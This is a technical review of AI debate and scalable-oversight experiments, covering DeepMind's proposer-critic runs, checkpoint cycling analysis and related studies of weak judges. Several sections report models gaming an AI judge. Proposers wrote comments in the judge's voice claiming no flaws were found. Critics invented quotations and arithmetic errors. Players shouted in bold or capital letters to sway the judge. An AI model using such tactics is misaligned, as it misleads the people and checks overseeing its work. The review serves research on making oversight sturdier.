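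## Google DeepMind's 2026 debate run and its comparison of checkpoints

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a debate experiment that used almost the same game as Wells and colleagues. The judge's verdicts remained a reliable indicator of the truth for much longer than in the earlier experiment. The researchers also matched checkpoints from different points in training against each other and saw no clear cycling.

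### Players, judge and rewards

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles, with a different prompt for each. The frozen judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about two-thirds of the problems. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The problems came from a private collection that resembles the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The researchers used half of the problems for training and half for validation. They used the known answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run.

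In the main version of the game, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic wrote one critique, and both could reason privately first. The judge then read the exchange and gave eight independent verdicts. If a share $r$ of them favoured the proposer, the proposer earned $r$ and the critic $1-r$. The game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, because subtracting 1/2 from each reward makes them sum to 0 without changing either player's incentives. Averaging eight verdicts makes the reward less noisy. If the judge accepts a given solution three times in four, a single verdict has a standard deviation of 0.43, and the average of eight has one of 0.15.

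For each problem, the training program picked one turn at random, kept everything before it fixed and sampled several versions of that turn. Only those versions contributed to the update, so about half of each batch trained the proposer and half the critic. Critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, and the penalty for going over grew with the number of extra words. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value.

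As in the run by Wells and colleagues, two kinds of comparison run had no critic. In the baseline, the reward came only from the judge's verdict, a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In the other, it came from the known answers.

### Reward, accuracy and the judge's correlation with the truth

In the baseline, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy rose briefly and then fell. With a critic, the reward rose less, and accuracy climbed more slowly to a higher peak and stayed near it.

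Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth scores 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1. As before, let $p$ be the share of solutions that are correct, and $a$ and $b$ the shares of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts. If $q$ is the share it accepts overall, then

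$$\text{MCC} = (a-b)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

The made-up figures below, for 100 solutions of which 75 are correct, show why this is a better alarm than judge accuracy.

| | Before hacking | After hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 70 of 75 | 75 of 75 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 10 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Judge accuracy | 85% | 78% |
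| MCC | 0.58 | 0.30 |

The judge now accepts nearly every solution. Its accuracy falls by only 7 points because most solutions are correct, but its MCC falls by almost half.

MCC also matters for the proposer's learning, because it is positive exactly when correct solutions earn more on average than wrong ones. In the example, that gap, $a-b$, shrinks from 0.53 to 0.12. It falls more steeply than MCC, so a moderate decline in MCC can accompany a large loss of training signal.

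MCC fell steadily in the baseline but held up for much longer with a critic, so correct solutions continued to receive higher rewards than wrong ones. Wells and colleagues had not measured this difference in rewards.

Peak accuracy on the validation problems was 74.7% for debate, 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on known answers. The share of the gap that debate closed is

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%.$$

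This figure is imprecise because it is the ratio of two small differences. The paper's error bounds imply a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 79%. The true interval is wider because the researchers counted several attempts at the same problem as independent, as they acknowledge.

The researchers reasonably consider the lasting plateau more important than the 2-point lead. The baseline peaks and then declines. A developer without known answers to check against could not tell when to stop training it, and would probably train past the peak.

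The pooled results come from three baseline runs with different random seeds, four debate runs and one run on known answers. Three of the debate runs had different word limits, and the fourth had a different prompt. Kenton and colleagues report that all four had similar dynamics and peaks, and varied about as much as the baseline runs. The plateau is therefore not peculiar to one word limit, but no debate set-up was repeated, so the chance variation within any one of them is unknown.

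The debating proposer's lower learning rate complicates the comparison. At any given step, it had received smaller updates than the baseline's proposer, from half as much of the batch. A baseline trained at the same pace would presumably also have taken longer to hack the judge, but the paper does not include one. Slower training makes it harder to explain why the debating proposer passed the baseline's best accuracy and then held steady.

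### What the players learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions at 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60% of the way.

In one published example, a boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, and a secretary types them from the top of the pile. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the problem asks for the number of possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may already be typed or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The proposer's solution also said that the critic could find no flaws and that this was an easy win, although this run had no critic. The judge accepted the solution. Over the run, the judge's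 written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Kenton and colleagues tried two other remedies that needed no critic. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better, and the proposer hacked the judge even faster. In the other, the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and made its accuracy decline faster.

The ability to exploit the judge seems to transfer easily between problems. Models trained on known answers earned much higher rewards on training problems than on validation problems, but the gap was small for models trained with a judge. Cutting the training set to a fifth of its size widened the gap a lot for training on known answers and only a little for training with a judge. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar errors across problems, while each problem requires different mathematics. If so, even a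 few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to exploit it everywhere.

In the debate runs, the proposer did not develop the baseline's hacking habits, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic mostly pointed out skipped steps or quibbled over the wording of the problem. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later. Under one of its two prompts it was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and under the other to argue against every solution, but after training it behaved the same way with both.

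In one published debate, the proposer's answer to a minimisation problem depended on a value that the variables could never reach. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge ruled against the proposer. In another, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself, but the judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

### Word limits and the difference from the earlier run

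The word limits were essential. Without them, as described in the first section, the critic wrote ever longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues also report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. In the run by Wells and colleagues, by contrast, the proposer kept improving although it mostly lost. A possible explanation is that the gap $a-b$ had almost closed, and that updates from the little training signal that remained made the proposer worse at mathematics.

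Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's advantage to seeing the solution before it writes. The critic can adapt its attack, while the proposer has to write something that will withstand any attack. The word limits offset this advantage, but 100 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. At 150 words the critic turned to bold text and emphatic language and could occasionally dominate, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Nobody has reported how far above 150 words the limit can rise before the critic dominates consistently. The result therefore applies to a game whose rules the researchers adjusted until it was balanced.

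| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Weaker judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | MATH, largely mastered at the start | harder, just under two-thirds solved at the start |
| Private reasoning | up to 768 tokens | no such limit |
| Length of a critique | up to 768 tokens | up to 50, 100 or 150 words |
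| Critic's turns | one or two | one |
| Judge under debate training | rejected more and more correct solutions | held up for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues point to the choice of task. The Qwen model, with its reasoning cut short, had little left to learn on MATH, whereas the DeepMind model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. This may well matter for accuracy, because a critic has an alternative to bluffing when there are real errors to find and it can still get better at finding them.

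It cannot fully explain the judge hacking, though, because DeepMind's own critic hacked the judge on the harder problems, with the stronger models, as soon as it could write at length. The word limit is the more likely cause. The number of turns may also contribute, because Wells and colleagues saw the judge's accuracy collapse in their four-turn game, where the critic spoke twice and could pretend to agree at first. Repeating their two-turn game with 100-word critiques would be an inexpensive way to find out.

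### A weaker judge and a third turn

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to under 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem by itself and had to rely on the debate. They then compared the baseline, the two-turn debate, and a three-turn debate in which the proposer answers the critique.

With this judge, the three-turn debate had the most stable MCC and the highest accuracy on validation problems, followed by the two-turn debate and then the baseline. The three-turn debate nearly matched the accuracy the two-turn debate had reached with the normal judge. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, the third turn brought no benefit.

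Wells and colleagues attributed judge hacking to the critic's one-sided reward and to the critic having the last word. The three-turn game keeps the one-sided reward but gives the proposer the last word, and the judge was harder to hack. This supports their claim about the last word, at least for a weak judge, although the third turn also gives the judge more information, which may explain some of the improvement. The third turn also slows training, because only a third of the sampled turns were opening solutions, compared with half in the two-turn game.

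The transcripts are less encouraging than the curves. In the two-turn debates with the weak judge, the critic mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. In the three-turn debates, the proposer learned to reply with capital letters and accusations, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the rebuttal.

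These runs also qualify the claim that debate kept the normal judge stable. Kenton and colleagues report that MCC in the weak-judge, three-turn runs started lower but declined at about the same rate as in the main debate runs, so the main runs declined somewhat too. Debate slowed the drift a great deal, but longer training would be needed to show whether debate stopped it.

### Starting from instructions to mislead

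In another set of runs, the proposer was prompted to hide a subtle mistake and give a wrong answer. In some runs with the weak judge, the critic was also prompted to bring about the wrong verdict by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones.

Early in training, the proposer followed the instruction to give a wrong answer, sometimes clumsily. In one transcript it openly wrote that it was supposed to answer incorrectly. It later learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy, which started much lower than in the ordinary runs, rose to about the same peak. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was the easier way to win.

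The critic's instruction had a more lasting effect. Late in training, the critic still invented arithmetic errors, and the weak judge still accepted its claims. MCC was lower than in debates with ordinary prompts, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same.

These runs provide some evidence on convergence that the researchers do not draw out. The same game, started from different behaviour, led to similar accuracy, which suggests that the proposer's result did not depend much on where it began. But the judge was worse in some of the debates, so they did not all end in the same state. The prompts also stayed in place throughout training, so they changed more than the starting point. An instruction in a prompt is also much easier to unlearn than a bad disposition acquired in training, a case the researchers leave for later work.

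### The matches between checkpoints

A stable self-play win rate can hide changes, so Kenton and colleagues compared checkpoints from one debate run with the 100-word limit. Each player's checkpoints debated opponents from the same point in training, from 5% of training earlier and from 5% later. A heatmap shows the proposer's win rates, with a column for each proposer checkpoint and a row for each critic checkpoint.

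For roughly the first 40% of training, later proposers won more often than earlier ones against the same critic, so the proposer was improving. The critic also improved for roughly the first 25% of training, when a given proposer's win rate fell against later critics. After those points, neither trend was consistent. Accuracy on the validation problems also levelled off at about 40%. The researchers conclude that both players may have stopped improving, that the win rates were "somewhat stable" from then on, and that there was no clear cycling.

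Together, the three observations make a reasonable case that learning slowed down. The case against cycling is weaker because the heatmap leaves out matches between non-adjacent checkpoints. If the checkpoints are 5% of training apart, there are 21 of them and 441 possible pairings, and the heatmap covers only the 61 on or next to the diagonal.

### What a slow cycle would look like

Suppose that the two players chase each other around a circle of strategies. A proposer saved at time $s$ beats a critic saved at time $t$ with probability

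$$w(s,t) = 0.6 + 0.2\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi(s-t)}{T}\right),$$

where $T$ is the time that one full cycle takes. When the checkpoints are equally old, the sine is zero and the proposer wins 60% of debates, so the self-play curve is flat. Let one cycle take the whole of training. The table compares this with steady progress, in which both players' skill numbers, as defined in the first section, grow at the same constant rate.

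| How much later the proposer's checkpoint is | Proposer's win rate, steady progress | Proposer's win rate, cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Same age | 60% | 60% |
| 5% of training | 66% | 66% |
| 25% | 85% | 80% |
| 50% | 96% | 60% |
| 75% | 99% | 40% |

The two are indistinguishable within 5% of training. Only matches between distant checkpoints would show that the latest proposer could no longer beat the earliest critics.

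Either progress or the first part of a cycle would therefore produce the early pattern in the heatmap. Accuracy rose over the same period, which is good evidence that the proposer really improved. The only comparable evidence for the critic is that the judge maintained its MCC while the proposer was learning.

The researchers did not see a consistent pattern after 40% of training, which counts against a cycle as large and as fast as the one in the table. Such a cycle should have kept producing the same 6-point differences, in the same direction, along every row and column. They could have missed a smaller, slower cycle. If the win rate swings by 10 points instead of 20 and a cycle takes twice as long as the run, checkpoints 5% apart differ by only 1.6 points, though a proposer half a run ahead of the critic would still win 70% of debates instead of 60%. They could also have missed a very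 fast cycle. If a full cycle takes 10% of training, neighbouring checkpoints are half a cycle apart, so the sine is zero again and the heatmap is flat.

The smallest difference the heatmap could reveal depends on the number of debates in each cell, and the paper gives no margins of error for the cells. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, used 200 rallies per pairing, which leaves a win rate near 50% uncertain by about 7 points either way. With that much uncertainty, even the 6-point differences in the table would be hard to see in a single cell. Detecting a difference of 1.6 points would require nearly 4,000 debates per cell. Averaging the comparison over all the late checkpoints would be much more sensitive, but Kenton and colleagues describe the pattern only qualitatively.

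Work on other games suggests that wider comparisons are worth making. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, trained agents in a simple game with several forms of self-play and found that their strategies cycled. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), language models wrote programs that competed for control of a simulated computer's memory. The researchers counted cycles directly, as sets of three programs in which each beats the next, and found 77% fewer when new programs trained against up to ten past opponents instead of only the last. DeepMind's players trained only against the current opponent, like the programs that cycled most in that study.

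Debate has a protection that these games may lack, because the critic must always argue against the proposer, and about a quarter of the proposer's answers are still wrong even at the peak. The critic therefore keeps getting practice at exposing errors, which makes the cycle of forgetting described by Irving and colleagues less likely. Cycles can still occur among ways of persuading the judge, such as a switch from attacking skipped steps to quibbling over wording and back.

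### Slow learning and shared weights

The reduced learning rate makes the heatmap harder to interpret. In the game $xy$ from the first section, 100 steps of size 0.1 take the players around the origin about 1.6 times, while 100 steps of size 0.025 take them only 0.4 of the way around. The smaller steps make training more stable, since the distance from the equilibrium grows by 8% per turn instead of 37%. But the players still circle, and the circling is harder to notice because the run may end before they complete a turn and neighbouring checkpoints are more alike.

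Sharing weights between the two roles raises a different problem. Let $J(\theta_P,\theta_C)$ be the proposer's average reward when the proposer has weights $\theta_P$ and the critic has weights $\theta_C$. If the players have separate weights, training comes to rest only where neither can gain by a small change:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_P}=0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_C}=0.$$

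If one set of weights serves both players and each gets half of the batch, it is enough that the two updates cancel:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_P}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_C}=0 \quad\text{at } \theta_P=\theta_C.$$

Training can then stop even though the proposer would gain from changing the shared weights in one direction and the critic from changing them in the other. The win rates would level off just as they do at an equilibrium. The different prompts let a large model keep its two roles partly separate, so the updates probably do not conflict everywhere. Kenton and colleagues recognise that the roles may interfere with each other's learning, and note that separate weights would take twice the memory.

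Shared weights also make the early evidence of progress harder to interpret. A model that gets better at mathematics will usually get better at both solving problems and finding mistakes, so rising win rates for the later version in each role may reflect a single improvement in mathematics instead of a separate improvement in each role.

### Opponents from outside the run

All the opponents in the heatmap came from the same run and were separated by at most 5% of training. The appendices contain no wider tournament and no test that trains a new critic or proposer against a frozen final player, so the final players' exploitability is unknown.

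Some stronger tests would need only saved checkpoints. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) describes how researchers who evolve competing agents test them against opponents from other runs of the same experiment, much as one tests a model on held-out data. The four DeepMind debate runs began with the same model and judge, so proposers from one run could be tested against critics from another. If the players had merely adapted to the opponents they trained with, they should do worse against opponents from other runs.

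The proposer trained on known answers reached 77.3% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the proposer trained by debate, so the debating proposer had not learned all that the model could. Kenton and colleagues cannot explain the gap. The more accurate proposer could also be tested in debates against the final critic. If it won more of them than the debating proposer did, the debating proposer was not playing its best response, and its plateau was not an equilibrium. If it won fewer, the judge was rewarding something besides correct answers.

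One experiment in the appendix comes close to a fresh-attacker test. The critic's reward had levelled off early in the main runs, and the researchers wanted to test whether it could improve further. They froze a proposer, the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and trained only the critic, this time using the known answers. In the first version, the critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well. In the second, it had to persuade the judge of the true verdict, whichever side that favoured. Its reward rose only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or because the judge tended not to change them.

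The main runs therefore plateaued early because the models struggled to use their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones to persuade the judge. This is discouraging for the theory of debate, in which an honest critic should easily be able to show the judge a real mistake. It may also help explain why the critic turned to quibbles and bluffs.

The experiment does not measure exploitability, because the frozen proposer did not come from a debate run and the critic was rewarded for the truth instead of for winning. It would measure exploitability if it froze the final proposer of a debate run and rewarded a new critic with $1-r$, as in the original game. If this critic soon won far more debates than the old one, the plateau at 40% of training was not an equilibrium.

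## Whether the opponent has to keep learning

The critic in DeepMind's run seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training. If a critic that never trained would have done just as well, the run's stable curves are weak evidence about the adversarial game. The players cannot cycle in response to each other when only one of them is learning, and a flat curve then shows only that the proposer has stopped improving against that particular critic.

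The game $xy$ from the first section shows how misleading such a curve can be. Suppose the second player is frozen at $y=-0.5$ and the first starts at $x=1$, with the same step size of 0.1 and the same limits of −2 and 2. Then $x$ falls by 0.05 at every step, reaches −2 after 60 steps and stays there. Training has settled, but exploitability, $2(|x|+|y|)$, has risen from 3 to 5, and a second player who was free to move could reduce the first player's payoff from 1 to −4.

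### Simulating self-play by selection

Arcadia Alignment compared fixed and optimised critics in 2026 without training either player. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A longer version added 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged every branch of the resulting tree "yes" or "no", and its probability of "yes" relative to "no" was used as the proposer's chance of winning. The tree with rebuttals took over 50,000 calls to the debating model and cost about $500 per question, so the main experiments covered only 28 questions: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a proof checker. Sonnet had solved each question in at most 60% of its attempts.

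The researchers simulated training with best-of-n. Rank the $N$ solutions by the judge's score, from $r=1$ for the lowest to $r=N$ for the highest, then draw $n$ of them with replacement and keep the best. The solution ranked $r$ wins if every draw has rank $r$ or lower, but not every draw has a rank below $r$:

$$P(r)=\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With $N=4$ and $n=2$, the probabilities from worst to best are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. A larger $n$ makes the best more probable without new text, so the researchers could adjust each player's optimisation separately on the same tree.

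The selection is nested, starting with the critic, which uses the same formula with the ranking reversed so that lower scores rank higher. The judge's average score under that critic becomes the solution's value, and the proposer's best-of-n then ranks solutions by value. In a made-up example, a correct solution scores 0.6 with any of four critiques, while a wrong one scores 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the critique. An unoptimised critic gives all four critiques equal weight, so the wrong solution averages 0.625 and ranks above the correct one. A best-of-2 critic puts a weight of 7/16 on the most damaging critique, which lowers the wrong solution's value to about 0.47 and puts the correct one ahead. Optimising the critic can also do harm if the most damaging critique of a correct solution is false but still lowers the judge's score.

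When Arcadia Alignment optimised the proposer against the judge alone, the proposer over-fitted on the programming and Lean questions, winning more often but becoming less accurate. On the ARC puzzles, its accuracy rose by about 20 points. Adding an unoptimised critic countered the over-fitting on programming and Lean, but optimising that critic up to best-of-10 made no detectable difference to the proposer's accuracy on any of the three tasks. A rebuttal helped on programming and ARC but hurt on Lean, and optimising the rebuttal made essentially no difference.

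On programming and ARC, debate did better than a proposer given a matching amount of extra thinking, so longer transcripts do not explain the gains there. On Lean, the extra thinking worked better than debate.

### What the simulation could have missed

The average hides differences between questions. On five of the ten programming questions, optimising the critic helped because the stronger critiques contained a numerical counterexample. In one case, the proposer had used a single sample input to guess a formula for the average length of a random walk. A weak critique reported that the formula matched small cases, and the solution scored 0.59. A stronger critique used a centre point with two neighbours, for which the formula gives 6, and gave the true value as 4. The score fell to 0. The true value is 5 (one step to reach the first neighbour, then four on average to reach the other), so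 the critique correctly rejected the formula but persuaded the judge with a wrong calculation.

On another question, even the best-of-10 critic could not find a working counterexample, and optimising it made the proposer less accurate.

Arcadia Alignment considers the overall question unresolved and gives three reasons why its method could miss a small benefit:

- A lightly optimised proposer has little to gain from any critic. If 40% of solutions are correct, two random draws are both wrong 36% of the time, so a best-of-2 proposer cannot exceed 64% accuracy even with a perfect judge.
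- A lightly optimised critic hardly changes the order of the solutions.
- A heavily optimised critic makes the estimate noisy. With 50 critiques, best-of-10 puts about 65% of the weight on the five most damaging ones.

The unoptimised critic was also a stronger baseline than its name suggests, because each solution's value was averaged over all 50 critiques. One of the researchers found in a follow-up analysis that averaging over more critiques had a large effect, while using the extra critiques to find the strongest one added very little, except on programming questions with rebuttals. Much of the critic's contribution may therefore come from making the judge's score steadier, which does not require an opponent that adapts.

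*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) supports a similar interpretation with a toy game whose best moves can be computed exactly. A judge classifies an image after seeing 4 of its 36 cells. In consultancy, one agent names a class and chooses all four cells. In debate, an opponent chooses two of the four to lower the judge's confidence in that class. The researchers set each player's strength by making it pick at random from a larger or smaller set of its best options.

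With a frozen judge, strengthening the consultant made it name the correct class less often, by 3.1 to 22.8 points across six versions of the datasets. In debate, accuracy at full strength ranged from 4.0 points below to 1.8 points above its level when both players chose cells at random. Strengthening only the opponent made the first player's answers slightly more honest. The researchers conclude that the opponent acts mostly as a regulariser, keeping the first player away from the rare combinations of cells that fool the judge. The result may depend on the images, because even randomly chosen cells usually pointed to the right class, whereas random lines from a book would be much less help in answering a question about it.

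### DeepMind's frozen critics

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, infer that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. In preliminary trials, they used frozen models as critics while the proposer trained, and the results were similar to or worse than those of the baseline without a critic.

The evidence for so strong a claim is thin. The paper describes the trials in a single sentence, together with others that allowed draws, and gives no curves or figures for either set. It is unclear how capable the frozen critics were, or whether the proposer peaked lower, declined sooner or both.

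Even if the result is right, it does not show that the critic must keep learning throughout the run. A critic that trained for the first quarter and then stopped might be enough. To test this, the researchers could freeze the critic at that point and train a new proposer against it from the beginning. If accuracy reached the same lasting plateau, most of the original run would not have needed a second learner. If accuracy peaked and then fell, the critic's later changes must have been restraining the proposer, even though they did not show up as progress in the matches between checkpoints.

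### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The two groups disagree most directly about whether a frozen critic is better than none. One likely reason is that best-of-$n$ selection optimises much more weakly than training. It can multiply the probability of any solution by at most $n$, so if a trick appears in one solution in 1,000, best-of-20 can raise its share to at most 2%. In DeepMind's baseline, by contrast, the trick of writing comments in the voice of the judge or a critic spread to almost every solution. Training could also spread solutions that a particular frozen critic cannot damage.

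Arcadia Alignment suggests that optimising the critic may start to matter only at that stage. In some of its experiments with a critic, the proposer's accuracy was starting to fall at the highest levels of selection, which may be an early sign of that stage. Selection also treats each question separately, so it cannot simulate a proposer that learns a trick on one problem and applies it to all the others.

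The critics' tasks also differed. Under selection, the proposer's underlying ability never changes, so a fixed critic cannot fall behind. In training, the proposer stops making the easier mistakes, and a frozen critic has to find the harder ones that remain. A critic that shares the proposer's weights gets better at mathematics as the proposer does, which would make joint training valuable even if the critic learned nothing about countering the proposer's latest tactics.

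The judges differed too. DeepMind's normal judge reasoned before deciding, which left less for a critic to add. Letting Arcadia Alignment's judge reason on the programming questions mainly improved the proposer's accuracy without a critic. Optimising the critic still made little difference.

### When a critic has something to add

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* directly measured what a fixed critic contributes. In each of five pairings, a stronger model acted as proposer and critic, and a weaker one judged whether the proposed answer was correct. The tasks were competitive programming and ARC-AGI-2 logic puzzles. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages a score for identifying correct answers with one for identifying wrong answers, so a judge could not score well by accepting nearly everything. They also examined samples of correct verdicts to see how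 often the judge had checked the answer for itself.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
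| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. A simpler prompt reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points, mostly because consultancy improved.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge also checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Both conditions were necessary. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was not meaningfully better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic to read. In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough.

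These conditions could explain DeepMind's disappointing trials. At the start of training, the judge was slightly better at the problems than the debating model. A frozen critic of about that strength would have helped the judge little, whereas a critic in training could overtake the judge. The single-word judge in the selection experiment was much weaker than Sonnet, so even a fixed critic had a large advantage. If this is the explanation, a strong enough frozen critic should have helped in DeepMind's game, at least until the proposer surpassed it.

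Five pairings are too few to establish the rule, and because both logic pairings benefited, the two conditions are hard to separate from the models' general ability. The critics' roles also differed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic could agree with the proposer, and in the three successful pairings the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's. A judge could achieve that by adopting the critic's position. When a critic objects to every solution, as DeepMind's did late in training, the judge cannot rely on the critic's position and has to assess the objection itself.

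The same study found that rebuttals added nothing. For the successful pairings, verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed in 94% to 99% of cases. The researchers limit this finding to judging finished answers, because rebuttals might still be useful in training.

### Answering the opponent's whole history

A player could also respond to everything its opponent has done so far, instead of to a frozen opponent or only the latest one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, analysed this approach for games with as many moves as there are possible texts. If the opponent has played $j_1,\dots,j_t$, the next move is

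$$i_{t+1}=\arg\max_i\left[\sum_{s=1}^{t}u(i,j_s)+\rho_i\right],$$

where $u(i,j)$ is the payoff of move $i$ against move $j$ and $\rho_i$ is random noise. Every past move counts equally, as in fictitious play. OpenAI's verifiers also trained on a mixture of past opponents, but its provers did not.

The theory depends on the noise, because no efficient method without it can guarantee good results in every game of this size. When noise is added, a player's average shortfall per round, compared with the best single move in hindsight, shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln N/T}$ for $N$ possible moves and $T$ rounds. The shortfall depends on $N$ only through its logarithm, so an enormous number of possible texts is manageable. In a zero-sum game, the players' average strategies then approach equilibrium.

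Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the effect of the noise. If the earlier moves were 4 rocks, 5 papers and 6 scissors, rock and scissors would each have earned a total of +1 against them, and paper −2. With Gumbel noise, a standard choice, the probability of each move is proportional to $e^{\eta S}$, where $S$ is the move's total and a larger $\eta$ means less noise. For $\eta=0.2$, the next player chooses rock 39% of the time, paper 22% and scissors 39%. The best reply to this mix gains about 0.18 points per game, compared with a full point against a player that always chooses scissors.

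The theory assumes an oracle that can find the best reply among all possible texts. Chen and colleagues instead used GPT-3.5 Turbo, as both debaters and judge, on 100 of the easier QuALITY questions. They did not train any weights or build a mixture of past opponents. After each of up to five rounds, the debaters received the probability that the judge gave to each answer. The researchers added random noise to those probabilities, made the debaters sample their words instead of always choosing the most likely ones, or did both.

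Doing both raised the share of correct verdicts, with a one-sided p-value of 0.045. Correcting for the comparison of three variants with the same control would raise that value well above the usual 0.05 threshold. The judge also abstained less often, which may account for part of the gain. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that randomness helps debaters, and it did not test whether training against their opponents' past strategies helps them.
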